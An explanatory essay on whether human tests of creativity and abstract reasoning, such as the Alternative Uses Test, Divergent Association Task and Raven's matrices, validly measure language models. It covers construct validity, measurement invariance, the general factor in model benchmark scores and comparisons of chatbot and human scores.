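# Can human tests of creativity and abstract reasoning validly measure what AI can do?

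## The tests and what it takes to trust a score

Psychologists use standardised tests to compare people on traits that nobody can observe directly, such as creativity or the ability to reason about unfamiliar patterns. Researchers now give many of the same tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn from huge collections of text. The models often score well. Some researchers and journalists read the scores as signs of creativity or intelligence, or of progress towards human ability in general. Others doubt that a test built for people measures the same thing in a program. Much of the disagreement depends on how people and models actually produce their answers.

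### Tests of creativity

Most creativity researchers define a creative idea as one that is both novel and appropriate. An appropriate idea makes sense for the task or has some use, and requiring this keeps out noise. *Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people answered a noun with a verb. Random verbs got the highest marks for novelty and the lowest for appropriateness, common verbs got the reverse, and creative answers fell in between.

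The American psychologist J. P. Guilford distinguished two kinds of thinking that contribute to creative ideas. Divergent thinking is producing many different answers to an open question, and convergent thinking is finding the one answer that fits several constraints. The Alternative Uses Test (AUT) is a test of divergent thinking. Its publisher's page, Mind Garden's *Alternate Uses*, traces it to a 1954 test that Guilford and three colleagues wrote for a study of creative thinking. Each item gives a familiar object, such as a newspaper, and its ordinary use, and the test taker lists up to six uncommon ones. Raters commonly count the uses (fluency), count the distinct kinds of use (flexibility) and judge how rare each use is among everyone's answers (originality). The rarity of an answer can change over time: using a paper clip to change the card in a smartphone was once a rare answer, but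 it had become one of the most common by the time Olson, Nahas and colleagues (2021) wrote *Naming unrelated words predicts creativity*.

E. Paul Torrance developed the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking (TTCT) in the 1960s. He had taught "difficult" pupils in rural Georgia and suspected that schools were missing their abilities. The TTCT is sold commercially and has a verbal half and a drawing half. Some American school systems use it to pick children for gifted programmes. In one drawing activity, the child has ten minutes to turn ten incomplete figures into pictures. *What do educators need to know about the Torrance Tests* (Alabbasi, Paek and colleagues, 2022) shows a figure that a pupil has made into a flower. The drawing earns a point for fluency because it uses the printed lines in a recognisable way, but none for originality because a flower is a common answer to that figure.

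Scoring of this kind takes trained people and a lot of time, so Olson and colleagues built the Divergent Association Task (DAT). Test takers name ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and software scores the average semantic distance between them, which is how far apart the words are when a computer model represents their meanings as vectors. The list *arm, eyes, feet, hand, head, leg, body* scored a low 50, while *hippo, jumper, machinery, prickle, tickets, tomato, violin* scored 95. Half the participants finished in under 90 seconds. The DAT measures novelty but not appropriateness, because the words don't have to suit any purpose. Olson told Popular Science, in *Can a viral psychology test show how creative you are?*, that it covers "just a small part of creativity".

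The Remote Associates Test (RAT) is a test of convergent thinking. Sarnoff Mednick developed it around 1960 to measure creative potential in adults, at first mostly students. He thought of creativity as joining distant associations into useful combinations. The test taker sees three words and looks for one that links them. For *cottage*, *swiss* and *cake*, the answer is *cheese*. An answer key makes the test easy to mark, but scorers count a clever link as wrong if the test's makers had not thought of it, which is odd for a test of creativity.

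### Tests of abstract reasoning

The other kind of test is meant to measure fluid reasoning, the ability to work out the rules and relations in an unfamiliar problem with as little help as possible from learned facts. Psychologists contrast it with knowledge gained through schooling and reading, such as vocabulary.

The British psychologist John C. Raven published his Progressive Matrices in 1938. Each item is a pattern with a piece missing, often a three-by-three grid, and the test taker picks the missing piece from a set of options. In an easy item, the top row might hold circles with one, two and three dots, the middle row squares with one, two and three dots, and the bottom row triangles with one and two dots, followed by a gap. The items use almost no language, so examiners could give them to people with very different schooling. The British forces used the test to sort recruits in the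 Second World War, and it is still a standard test in research and in clinics.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised letter-string analogies in the 1980s as a miniature setting for studying analogy, and with Melanie Mitchell he built a program to solve them. In a typical puzzle, the solver is told that *abc* changes to *abd* and has to say what *ijk* changes to. Most people say *ijl*, on the rule "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". The answer *ijd* fits the example just as well, on the rule "replace the last letter with *d*". The puzzles were never meant for ranking people, although psychologists have since given them to people for comparison.

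ARC-AGI goes further in that direction. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first version in 2019 in order to compare programs with people. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the unstated rule that turns each input into its output, and applies that rule to a new input. Here is a made-up item in the same style, much smaller than most real ones, with digits for colours and 0 for an empty cell:

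```
Example 1          Example 2          Test

2 0 0    0 0 0     0 4 0    0 0 0     0 0 5
0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     0 0 0 -> 0 0 0     6 0 0 -> ?
0 0 3    2 0 3     1 0 0    1 4 0     0 0 0
```

The coloured cells drop to the bottom of their columns, so the answer has 6, 0 and 5 in its last row and nothing above. Versions 1 and 2 of ARC-AGI use static grids like these. Version 3 uses small interactive games whose rules the solver has to discover by acting.

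### What makes a score trustworthy

A driving test can illustrate the terms psychologists use to judge whether a test score can be trusted. The examiner wants to know whether a candidate can drive safely, but can only watch one trip of perhaps forty minutes and count the faults. The ability to drive safely is the construct, the trait that the test's makers want to measure but cannot observe directly.

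A test is reliable if it gives consistent results. If the same driver gets four faults from one examiner on Monday and nineteen from another on Tuesday, the count is of little use. Consistency is not enough, though, because examiners who marked only parallel parking might agree perfectly and still license some dangerous drivers.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects what the test is meant to measure and not something else. Suppose a driving school finds out the driving test route and drills its pupils on those junctions, so their fault counts fall. The counts are as consistent as before, but they now partly reflect memory of the route.

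Predictive validity is how well a score predicts performance outside the test, within the population tested. If a driving test has predictive validity for new drivers, those with fewer faults tend to have fewer crashes later. But even a strong correlation among human learners would not establish whether fault counts predict anything about a driverless car that took the same test.

A norm is the distribution of scores in a reference group of people, which psychologists use to turn a raw score into a percentile or an IQ. Nine faults on a driving test is hard to judge without one. It would look good if, say, 70% of last year's candidates had more faults, but poor compared with a group of professional drivers.

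The TTCT is an example of the work needed to assemble this evidence for a real test. Alabbasi and colleagues cite a study by its publisher, covering about 61,000 American pupils, in which scorers agreed at least 90% of the time. The publisher supplies percentile tables by age and school grade and updates the norms every ten years, because answers that were rare for one generation can be common for the next. To assess predictive validity, Torrance began testing Minneapolis schoolchildren in 1958 and followed up 211 of them 22 years later. Their scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.58 with measures of adult creative achievement, and so accounted for between a seventh and a third of the variation in those measures. After fifty years, the scores still correlated moderately with creative achievement in private life, but not with publicly recognised work. The review is sympathetic to the test, and one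 of the reviewers, Bonnie Cramond, led the forty-year follow-up, but few psychological tests have comparable evidence behind them.

Even so, what the test measures is hard to treat as a single quantity called creativity, despite the test's name. The same review cites a correlation of only 0.06 between performance on the verbal and drawing halves, so a child's rank on one half is almost no help in predicting their rank on the other.

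Psychologists usually argue for construct validity using several kinds of evidence. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) lists two of the standard checks: a test should correlate with measures of related traits, and it should not correlate with measures of unrelated ones. Olson and colleagues ran the first check on the DAT, using only human participants. In one sample, DAT scores correlated at 0.32 with originality on the AUT, and at 0.50 among the 57 people who had followed the instructions most closely. People who took the DAT twice, two weeks apart, got similar scores (a correlation of 0.73), which is respectable for a ninety-second task.

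Human tests appeal to AI researchers largely because they come with this body of evidence, which ordinary AI benchmarks (sets of tasks for ranking models) tend to lack. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) attributes the difference to benchmark builders mostly wanting to rank models on tasks, with validity not their main concern. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues in which a little under half of the benchmarks came with no evidence or argument for construct validity. A test with sixty years of research behind it could help fill this gap if that research also applies to a new kind of test taker.

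### From an answer to a forecast

Psychologists have long disagreed about what exactly is valid when a test is valid. On the account that Michael Kane developed, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning, validity belongs to an interpretation of a score and not to the test. One AUT score can support a modest conclusion and fail to support an ambitious one. Whoever draws the conclusion has to spell out each step of the inference and the conditions under which that step holds, and doubts about any step carry over to the result. For the tests above, the full inference runs like this:

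response → score → comparison with people → trait → forecast

The whole argument can be much less likely to hold than any one of its four steps. For example, if each step had an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the whole argument would have about a 41% chance.

Readers can skip much of this without noticing, as a headline from September 2023 shows. MIT Technology Review's *AI just beat a human test for creativity* reported on an experiment by the psychologists Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini. To its credit, the headline also included the question of what that even means. For *Best humans still outperform artificial intelligence in a creative divergent thinking task* (2023), Koivisto and Grassini gave the AUT to 256 people and three chatbots, with *rope*, *box*, *pencil* and *candle* as the objects.

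The researchers scored the responses in two ways. Software measured the semantic distance between the object and each suggested use, and six people who did not know that chatbots had taken part rated each use from 1 to 5. The raters were highly consistent with one another (0.88 or better for every object, where 1 is perfect), but the two methods agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.55. The raters put GPT-4 clearly ahead of the other two chatbots, while the three chatbots' software scores did not differ significantly. The researchers also had to delete "DIY" from answers such as "DIY cat bed", because the extra letters raised the distance score without changing the idea. So a claim that chatbots "beat" people depends on the scoring method, although here the chatbots scored above the average person on both.

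The comparison with people is weaker than it sounds. The people were paid online participants aged 19 to 40, nearly all in Britain and North America, who had thirty seconds per object. The chatbot ratings came from 33 sessions with three programs. Koivisto and Grassini treated each session as a separate person, though they had noticed that the chatbots repeated some answers across sessions. They also told the chatbots how many ideas to give and to keep each to three words or fewer, to match what people typed. Under these conditions, the average rating was 2.91 for the chatbots and 2.47 for the people. If the human ratings follow a bell curve, the average session scored higher than roughly four in five people.

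Whether the best humans still win, as the paper's title claims, also depends on the scoring. A person nearly always got the highest score on individual objects. But the best-rated chatbot session averaged 3.69 over all four objects, while the best-rated person averaged 3.56.

The next step is to infer more of the trait from a higher score. Ryan Burnell of the Alan Turing Institute told MIT Technology Review that a model may have drawn on its training data, which could include the test itself. In that case the score measures prior knowledge of the task. Grassini acknowledged to PsyPost, in *Artificial intelligence outperforms the average human in a creative thinking test* (2023), that the task may have tested the chatbots' memory. The paper adds that people may also recall uses they have seen before. But psychologists can read a person's score as a sign of creativity despite some recall, because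 they have decades of data on how human AUT scores relate to other things people do. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* that calling a chatbot more creative than a person because it scored higher on the same test presupposes that the test measures the same construct in both. Psychologists call the formal version of this requirement measurement invariance, which requires that a given level of the trait produce the same distribution of scores in every group compared. Researchers skip this step as readily as journalists do. Hubert, Awa and Zabelina (2024) gave three divergent thinking tasks to GPT-4 and 151 people, and the title of their paper says that language models are "more creative than humans" on such tasks.

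Most readers ultimately want a forecast of what a system can do in practice. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that users and policymakers care little about any particular mathematics benchmark and a great deal about whether a system can do mathematics, since that decides whether it can file their taxes. With creativity, they might want to know whether a chatbot can do the work of an advertising copywriter, and Koivisto and Grassini open their paper with worries about jobs. The AUT predicts creative achievement only weakly in people. Schapiro and colleagues cite meta-analyses in which AUT scores correlate at about 0.17 to 0.22 with self-reported creative achievements, which is less than 5% of the variation. A forecast about chatbots would need a separate correlation, measured across many models, between AUT scores and the quality of the copy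 the models write. Koivisto and Grassini tested three chatbots on four household objects and collected no data of that kind.

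## Whether people and models are measured on the same trait

Anyone who calls a chatbot more creative than a person because of a test score is assuming measurement invariance, meaning that the test measures the same trait in the same way for both. Psychologists developed ways to check this assumption when comparing groups of people, such as native and non-native speakers of English who take the same test.

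### How test makers calibrate a test

A psychological test starts as a list of questions that its makers hope will reflect some trait, and they need data from people to find out whether it does. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the steps with the Big Five Inventory-2, a personality questionnaire. Its makers started from a theory that personality varies along five dimensions, including open-mindedness. For each dimension, they wrote statements for English-speaking adults, such as "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", with five possible answers from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

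A sample of such adults then answers the questions, and the researchers run a factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden variables (factors) that could explain the correlations among many answers. If people who call themselves inventive also tend to agree with the other open-mindedness statements, those answers share a factor. The researchers rewrite or drop statements that go with the wrong factor, collect more data, and check the result on answers they did not use to choose the statements. Only then can they score one person's answers and test whether the score predicts what that person does.

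All of this ties the score to the people in the sample. Nobody gives the SAT, an American university admissions test, to young children, because its makers built it for older adolescents. Sühr and colleagues think language models are a much worse fit for human tests than young children are for the SAT, and they call reading a model's score as a measurement of the human trait an "ontological error". They compare it to strapping a heart-rate monitor to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero would not mean that the robot had died.

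One part of their argument is that population mismatch is a problem with the test. Its makers calibrated it on people, so its questions may relate to the trait differently in models. The test could then measure the trait wrongly even if models have it. Researchers can check for this by giving the test to models and rerunning the factor analysis, and they might be able to fix it by recalibrating the test.

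Construct mismatch occurs when a trait defined for people does not apply to models. Psychologists derived the trait of open-mindedness from how people, who have bodies and social lives, differ from one another. Models may differ from one another in quite different ways. If so, recalibrating the test would not help, because models would have no such trait to measure.

The word "ontological" overstates the argument, since Sühr and colleagues write that nobody can prove that models lack personality. They do show that a human-looking score is poor evidence of a human trait, because such scores are easy to get. On the five-point scale above, the human averages for the five dimensions lie between about 2.9 and 3.7. Because some of the questionnaire's statements have reversed wording, a program that gave the same answer to every statement would also score near the middle.

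Construct mismatch is harder to test. If models' answers to the questions correlated with one another as people's do, and the scores predicted the same sorts of behaviour, it would be difficult to say how the models' trait still differed from the human one. Sühr and colleagues seem to accept this, since they ask that any claim about machine intelligence fit the network of relations that psychologists have established for the human trait.

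### One score, two trait levels

The simplest way to write the link between a score and a trait is as a straight line:

X = α + λξ + ε

Here X is the score on one question and ξ is the test taker's level of the trait. The loading λ is how much the score changes when the trait rises by one unit. The intercept α is the expected score at a trait level of zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as luck or a misread question.

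The psychometrician William Meredith gave the standard definition of measurement invariance in 1993. A score X is invariant with respect to a group g if

F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

for every score and every trait level y, where F is the distribution of scores. In other words, once we know how much of the trait a test taker has, learning that it is a model and not a person should tell us nothing more about its score. For the straight line, this means that α, λ and the distribution of ε have to be the same in both groups.

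An invented example shows what can happen otherwise. Suppose that people and models both have some trait and that we can place them on a common scale for it. For people, α is 2 and λ is 0.8. For models, α is 4 and λ is 0.1. Leaving out ε, the expected scores are:

| Trait level | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 4.1 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 4.2 |
| 3 | 4.4 | 4.3 |
| 4 | 5.2 | 4.4 |

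When a person's score is 2 plus 0.8 per unit of the trait and a model's is 4 plus 0.1 per unit, a score of 4.4 implies a trait level of 3 in the person but 4 in the model. If both have a trait level of 2, the model scores 0.6 higher than the person. If both have a trait level of 4, the model scores 0.8 lower.

The low loading also makes it hard to compare models with each other. If chance adds 0.2 to a score, the implied trait level rises by 0.25 units for a person and by 2 units for a model.

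On a creativity test, the intercept α could differ for trivial reasons. In Koivisto and Grassini's experiment, for example, the word "DIY" inflated scores. A test taker that habitually added such words would have a higher α without being more creative.

Psychologists check invariance in stages. Configural invariance means that the same questions group under the same factors in both populations. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2026) asks for scalar invariance, or its equivalent for ranked answers, before anyone interprets a difference between human and model scores. The invented test above could pass the configural stage and still mislead anyone who compared the average scores of people and models.

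These checks need a sample of test takers who differ from one another, and it is not obvious what counts as such a sample for models. Some researchers treat each run of one model as a different person. Others count each model as an individual, but Sühr and colleagues point out that many of the roughly 4,500 models on one public leaderboard are adaptations of a few originals.

### Whether human questionnaires keep their structure

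Sühr and colleagues took the crowd approach and gave the Big Five Inventory-2 to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times. The statement about being inventive had a loading on open-mindedness of 0.60 in a sample of 470 people and 0.25 in GPT-4. Squaring these loadings shows that the trait accounts for 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement, but only about 6% in GPT-4's. The researchers also had to drop 18 of the 60 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer every time. However, they tested only one old model, and random variation between its runs may have little in common with the differences between people.

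*Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) gives stronger evidence because it compares 56 models, using questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and attitudes to risk. A tendency to favour one end of the scale, or one labelled option, regardless of the question's content accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation between models, compared with 9% to 16% in people. Because so little of a model's profile came from the content of the questions, the researchers could change the profile by choosing different questions.

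The usual reliability checks can miss that a test isn't measuring the same trait in models as in people. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes earlier work by Dorner and colleagues in which three models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, a bias of up to 1.5 scale points. The five-factor personality structure fitted their answers badly, even where a standard index of consistency among the questions was acceptable.

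Correlations between tests can also mislead. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models standard scales of sexism, racism and moral values. The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people, for instance at 0.47 between sexism and racism. But when the models wrote reference letters and recommended neighbourhoods to people moving house, those with lower sexism and racism scores tended to show more bias. Jung and colleagues suspect that blunt statements about women or Black people trigger safety training that an ordinary reference letter does not. If so, that training could lower both scores together and produce the correlation without any underlying attitude.

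Some results conflict with this. In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave four older models a survey about product recommendations on Amazon. They report that the answers "generally met all validity criteria", although LLaMA-2 fell short on one. To get varied answers, they set the first answer at random and let the model continue with its earlier answers in view. A model with a 7 already in its context for one question about usefulness will probably give a high answer to the next, so the correlations between answers may only show that models keep a text consistent.

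*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) looks at models that are given facts about particular people and answer as those people. In many conditions, the models' answers to personality questions grouped as people's answers do, in some cases after the researchers removed questions that did not fit. This is better evidence than the Amazon survey, but it is evidence of configural invariance, which is not enough to justify comparing the average scores of people and models. The models' answers also vary because the descriptions they were given are of different real people, so the grouping may reflect those people's traits rather than the models'.

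All these figures come from scales of personality, attitudes and risk preference, not tests of ability. A personality questionnaire has no right answers, and a habit of agreeing has no obvious counterpart when the task is to name ten unrelated nouns or find the missing piece of a pattern. The results show that invariance can fail badly when models take human tests, but not how badly it fails on the AUT or Raven's matrices.

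### A common factor among models

There is less evidence on ability tests, and most of it is about whether models that do well on one test also do well on others, which is a different question. Charles Spearman noticed in 1904 that people's scores on very different mental tests all correlate positively, and he proposed a single underlying variable, *g*, or general intelligence. The dominant modern account, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, puts *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and memory below it and dozens of narrow abilities below those.

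Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, tried to find this hierarchy in models. They downloaded the scores of 3,862 models from a public repository in March 2024 and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They then assigned 12 tests to four of the human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of specific domains. The planned structure of four abilities under one general factor did not work because the analysis produced negative variances, which are impossible.

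The correlations suggest why. HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene is likely to continue, was in the fluid-reasoning group. It correlated at 0.95 with a sentence-comprehension test from the reading group, but at only 0.45 with a mathematics test from its own group.

This is weak evidence that the human structure fails for models. Ilić and Gignac had no human scores on the same 12 tests, so we can't tell whether people's scores would have fitted the four-ability scheme any better. None of the tests resembled Raven's matrices, and the researchers rate their measures of fluid reasoning as acceptable at best.

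The models' test scores shared a strong common factor. The average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. One factor accounted for 66% of the variation, compared with 40% to 50% in people. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) later found a similar pattern, with one factor accounting for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

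The size of the general factor in models' scores doesn't show that they have general intelligence, or a stronger form of it than ours, because it measures how closely the scores move together and not what causes them to. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) distinguishes between *g* as a single number that summarizes much of the correlation among scores and *g* as a capacity that causes the correlation. Psychologists still disagree about whether people have such a capacity.

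If children aged five to fifteen take a reading test and run a race, their results will correlate because older children are better at both. That correlation isn't evidence of a general reading-and-running ability. Model size could have the same effect as age. Suppose that scores on two tests each have a part that depends on size, with a variance of 4, and an unrelated part of their own, with a variance of 1. The tests will correlate at 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, even though their scores are uncorrelated among models of the same size.

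The thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* analyses 4,395 models on 19 tasks and finds a dominant factor that accounts for 72% of the variation the tasks share. A model's number of parameters (the values set in training) accounts for about 47% of the differences on that factor. The thesis therefore treats the factor as a proxy for size, and shows that it splits up when a statistical model accounts for size.

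I would be wary of that last step, or at least of what it seems to prove.

 

The statistical model also rescales the scores to allow for floors and ceilings. Rescaling alone, without any information about size, splits the factor into pieces that account for 41%, 37% and 14% of the shared variation, almost the same as the full model's 41%, 36% and 14%. A simpler check in the same thesis is more informative. Allowing for each model's size lowers the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer does something similar with release dates, because each new model is meant to improve on the last. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks, one component accounts for 90% of the variation, and for 77% after he removes the steady improvement over time.

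So neither size nor date explains the whole factor. Part of it could arise because companies train their models on overlapping collections of text and tune them with the same well-known benchmarks in mind. A shared capacity for solving problems could also contribute, but these correlations can't distinguish it from the other explanations. Adding another benchmark that correlates with the rest would not help much. As Sühr and colleagues note, if the existing benchmarks do not measure intelligence, a new one that correlates with them probably doesn't either.

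The case for human *g* also rests on more than one set of correlations. Krakauer cites work in which the general factors from independently built test batteries correlated above 0.95, and *g* predicts job performance, education and health. A factor found in models would need its own evidence, and researchers would have to give people and models the same tests to show that it was the *same* factor. Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what a model has learned in training.

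### Two defences of human tests

The simplest way to defend using human tests on AI is to make no claim about a trait. A researcher can report that GPT-4's suggested uses for a rope were rated higher than most people's without needing a factor model. Lin's workflow allows this because the evidence it requires depends on the claim. Someone who uses a model to label texts has to show that it labels them accurately, whereas someone who says that the model has a psychological property has to validate the whole test. Sühr and colleagues also grant that benchmarks have worked well for ranking machine learning methods. When researchers rebuilt two well-known sets of test images, the programs' accuracy changed but their ranking held.

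This defence is sound, but it gives up most of what made human tests attractive. Hardly anyone needs six unusual uses for a newspaper. Psychologists care about the answers because they can infer a little from them about other things in a person. This is less of a problem for a programming benchmark, because the task is at least close to work that someone wants done.

Even a claim about performance should specify which tasks it covers. Lin cites an experiment with puzzles about what a character falsely believes, in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it, so the claim that GPT-4 solves these puzzles was true for only one wording. Rankings that include people are also less dependable than rankings of models alone. According to Sühr and colleagues, rankings stay stable only among models with the same training data, so a model that outperforms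 people on one task may do worse than them on another.

The other defence is to adopt a human theory on purpose. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the range and proficiency of its cognitive abilities. Because people are the only existing example of general intelligence, the definition takes its ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence. Each ability is worth 10%, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI.

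One advantage of this definition is that psychologists drew up the theory behind it without any AI system in mind. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also points out that a system can't pass by excelling at a favourable subset of the abilities. The definition can list the abilities a system must have, as a job description does, without assuming that they are organised in models as they are in people. The failure of Ilić and Gignac's four-ability structure is therefore no objection to it.

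A vocabulary test for people can use just a few dozen words, because people who know those words tend to know thousands of others of similar difficulty. Psychologists have checked this pattern in people, but awarding a model its 10% for any of the ten abilities requires either a much broader set of tasks or evidence that a small set represents the rest in models too. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* similarly distinguishes the human theory, which has an independent origin, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and certify a system. Decades of human data support the theory but don't validate those decisions.

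The equal weights are one such decision. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to a well-educated adult. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence should instead mean adequacy across all the abilities, because an extreme deficit in one usually causes people serious problems in daily life. A harmonic mean, which low values pull down sharply, would give the same system a score of zero.

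## Scoring creativity by the distance between words

The Divergent Association Task (DAT), which asks for ten unrelated nouns, is easy to give to a language model. A researcher can collect thousands of lists overnight and have software score them. The scoring relies on software being able to measure how far apart two words are in meaning.

### From ten nouns to a number

Language software represents a word as a list of numbers, called an embedding or a vector. The DAT uses GloVe, a program that compiled 300 numbers for each word from billions of web pages. Words that people use in similar contexts get similar lists, so *cat* and *dog* are close together. Olson and colleagues give *cat* and *thimble* as a pair that is further apart.

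If we think of each list as an arrow, the usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The top half is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and the bottom half is the product of the two arrows' lengths. For example, if we invent two-number lists of (3, 1) for *cat*, (2, 1) for *dog* and (1, 3) for *thimble*, the cosine is 0.99 for *cat* and *dog* and 0.6 for *cat* and *thimble*. Arrows that point the same way have a cosine of 1, and arrows at right angles have a cosine of 0.

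The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus their cosine. The DAT score is the average distance over all pairs of words, multiplied by 100:

DAT = 100 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ (1 − cos(wᵢ, wⱼ)), summed over all i ≠ j

Here n is the number of words, and the sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose three words have cosines of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 with one another (invented numbers again). The distances are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and their average is 0.8, so the list scores 80. Most people score between 50 and 100.

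Only the first seven valid nouns count, which makes 21 pairs. According to the *Frequently asked questions* page on the test's website, the three spare words allow for misspellings, and nobody in the first study gave fewer than seven valid words. Some other researchers have not followed this rule. For example, Hubert and colleagues scored every valid word.

GloVe's distances only approximate differences in meaning. *Light* and *darkness* are opposites but fairly close in GloVe, because people write about them in the same contexts. Rare words, by contrast, tend to look far from everything else, so a list of obscure nouns can get a high score without much thought. According to the website, people can also raise their scores by choosing words that rhyme or start with the same letter. The test's makers usually set a four-minute limit to give people less time to think of such tricks, and they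 count only a person's first attempt.

### 100,000 people and a few chatbots

The best-known comparison of people and models on the DAT is *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026). The human sample was 100,000 English speakers who had taken the DAT on the test's website, half men and half women, with equal numbers in five age groups. About 80% were American. The researchers collected 500 lists from each of nine models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3, Gemini Pro and four smaller open models.

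GPT-4 scored above the human average. Gemini Pro did not differ statistically from people, and the rest scored lower, including the newer GPT-4-turbo. The researchers then tested a wider set of models, released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several beat the average person, but none beat the average of the top half of people.

That last result compares the models with the average of the top half of people, and a model can score below that average while still outscoring most people. If human scores follow a bell curve, the average of the top half is at about the 79th percentile. GPT-4 averaged 85.6 at its highest temperature (the setting that controls how much chance goes into a model's choice of words), which was higher than 72% of people.

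The comparison also favours people slightly, because the researchers picked the top half using the same scores that they then averaged, and some of those people scored high partly by luck. If the website's visitors are as consistent as Olson and colleagues' participants were (a correlation of 0.73 between two attempts), the top half would average about 0.58 standard deviations above the mean on a second attempt, down from 0.80, which would put their average at the 72nd percentile, the same as GPT-4.

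Other comparisons of models with people have produced conflicting results. Chen and Ding (2023) found in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* that GPT-4 scored higher than 96% of people. *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity* found that models were no more creative than people on average, and that people did better at the top of the range. Differences in the human samples, the model versions and their settings could all contribute to the conflict. The average person scored 76.95 in Hubert and colleagues' sample and 80.86 among the 26,585 people in Zhuo, Tong and colleagues (2026), *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, so a model that scored 79 would be above the human average in the first sample but below it in the second.

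The models were also old by the time the 100,000-person study appeared in a journal. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had posted a first version in May 2024, and by January 2026 GPT-4 was almost three years old. Schapiro and colleagues have since tested 55 models, again using GloVe:

| | DAT score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89.7 |
| GPT-5 | 89.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.6 |
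| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.9 |
| Average person (Olson and colleagues' data) | 78.4 |

People's scores in this comparison had a standard deviation of 6.4. If they followed a bell curve, the top half would average about 83.5 and the top tenth about 89.6. GPT-5.4 scores above both averages, but it would fall just short of the top tenth in Zhuo and colleagues' higher-scoring sample.

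These newer scores may slightly overstate the models' performance, because Schapiro and colleagues' prompt omitted the standard rule against specialised vocabulary. One of GPT-5.4's lists began *quasar, teaspoon, democracy, fungus, ankle*, and a person carefully following that rule might have hesitated to include *quasar*.

A model does not need to be very capable to score high. In the table, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, outscored GPT-4o by four points. Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models and found that larger models scored higher, but that the gains shrank as size increased, although they had to guess the sizes of the OpenAI and Anthropic models.

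Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues concluded from the gap at the top that fears of AI replacing creative professionals "remain premature". A list of nouns seems very unlikely to settle that question either way. If their inference were sound, GPT-5.4's score would give writers a reason to start worrying.

### Random nouns score higher

To check that the models were not producing arbitrary words, Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues also asked them to "make a list of 10 words". Every model scored higher with the real instructions, which shows that the models respond to the request for different words. But this is a weak check on randomness, because a chatbot asked to list ten words does not pick them at random from the dictionary.

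In the stronger check, Nakajima and colleagues gave the DAT to 15 models, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compared them with two baselines they considered non-creative. For the first, a program drew 500 sets of ten random nouns from WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. For the second, the researchers told the same models to give ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score".

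They also replaced GloVe with Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a neural network built to compare the meanings of sentences, because GloVe represents rare words poorly, which would give random dictionary nouns an unfair advantage. SBERT splits an unfamiliar word into more familiar pieces, which it can use to represent the word. Using rarer words raised a list's score less with SBERT than with GloVe at every temperature. With GloVe, the models ranked in much the same order as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues had found, and the SBERT ranking was similar, with a correlation of 0.73 between the two embeddings.

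Even with SBERT, no family of models scored higher than the random nouns at any temperature. Telling the models to maximise the score also raised it for most families.

Nobody thinks that picking words at random is creative, so if doing that scores higher than every model, a high score alone can't be evidence of creativity. Schapiro and colleagues also tested a simple algorithm that keeps adding the word furthest from those already chosen, and it scored higher than people or models.

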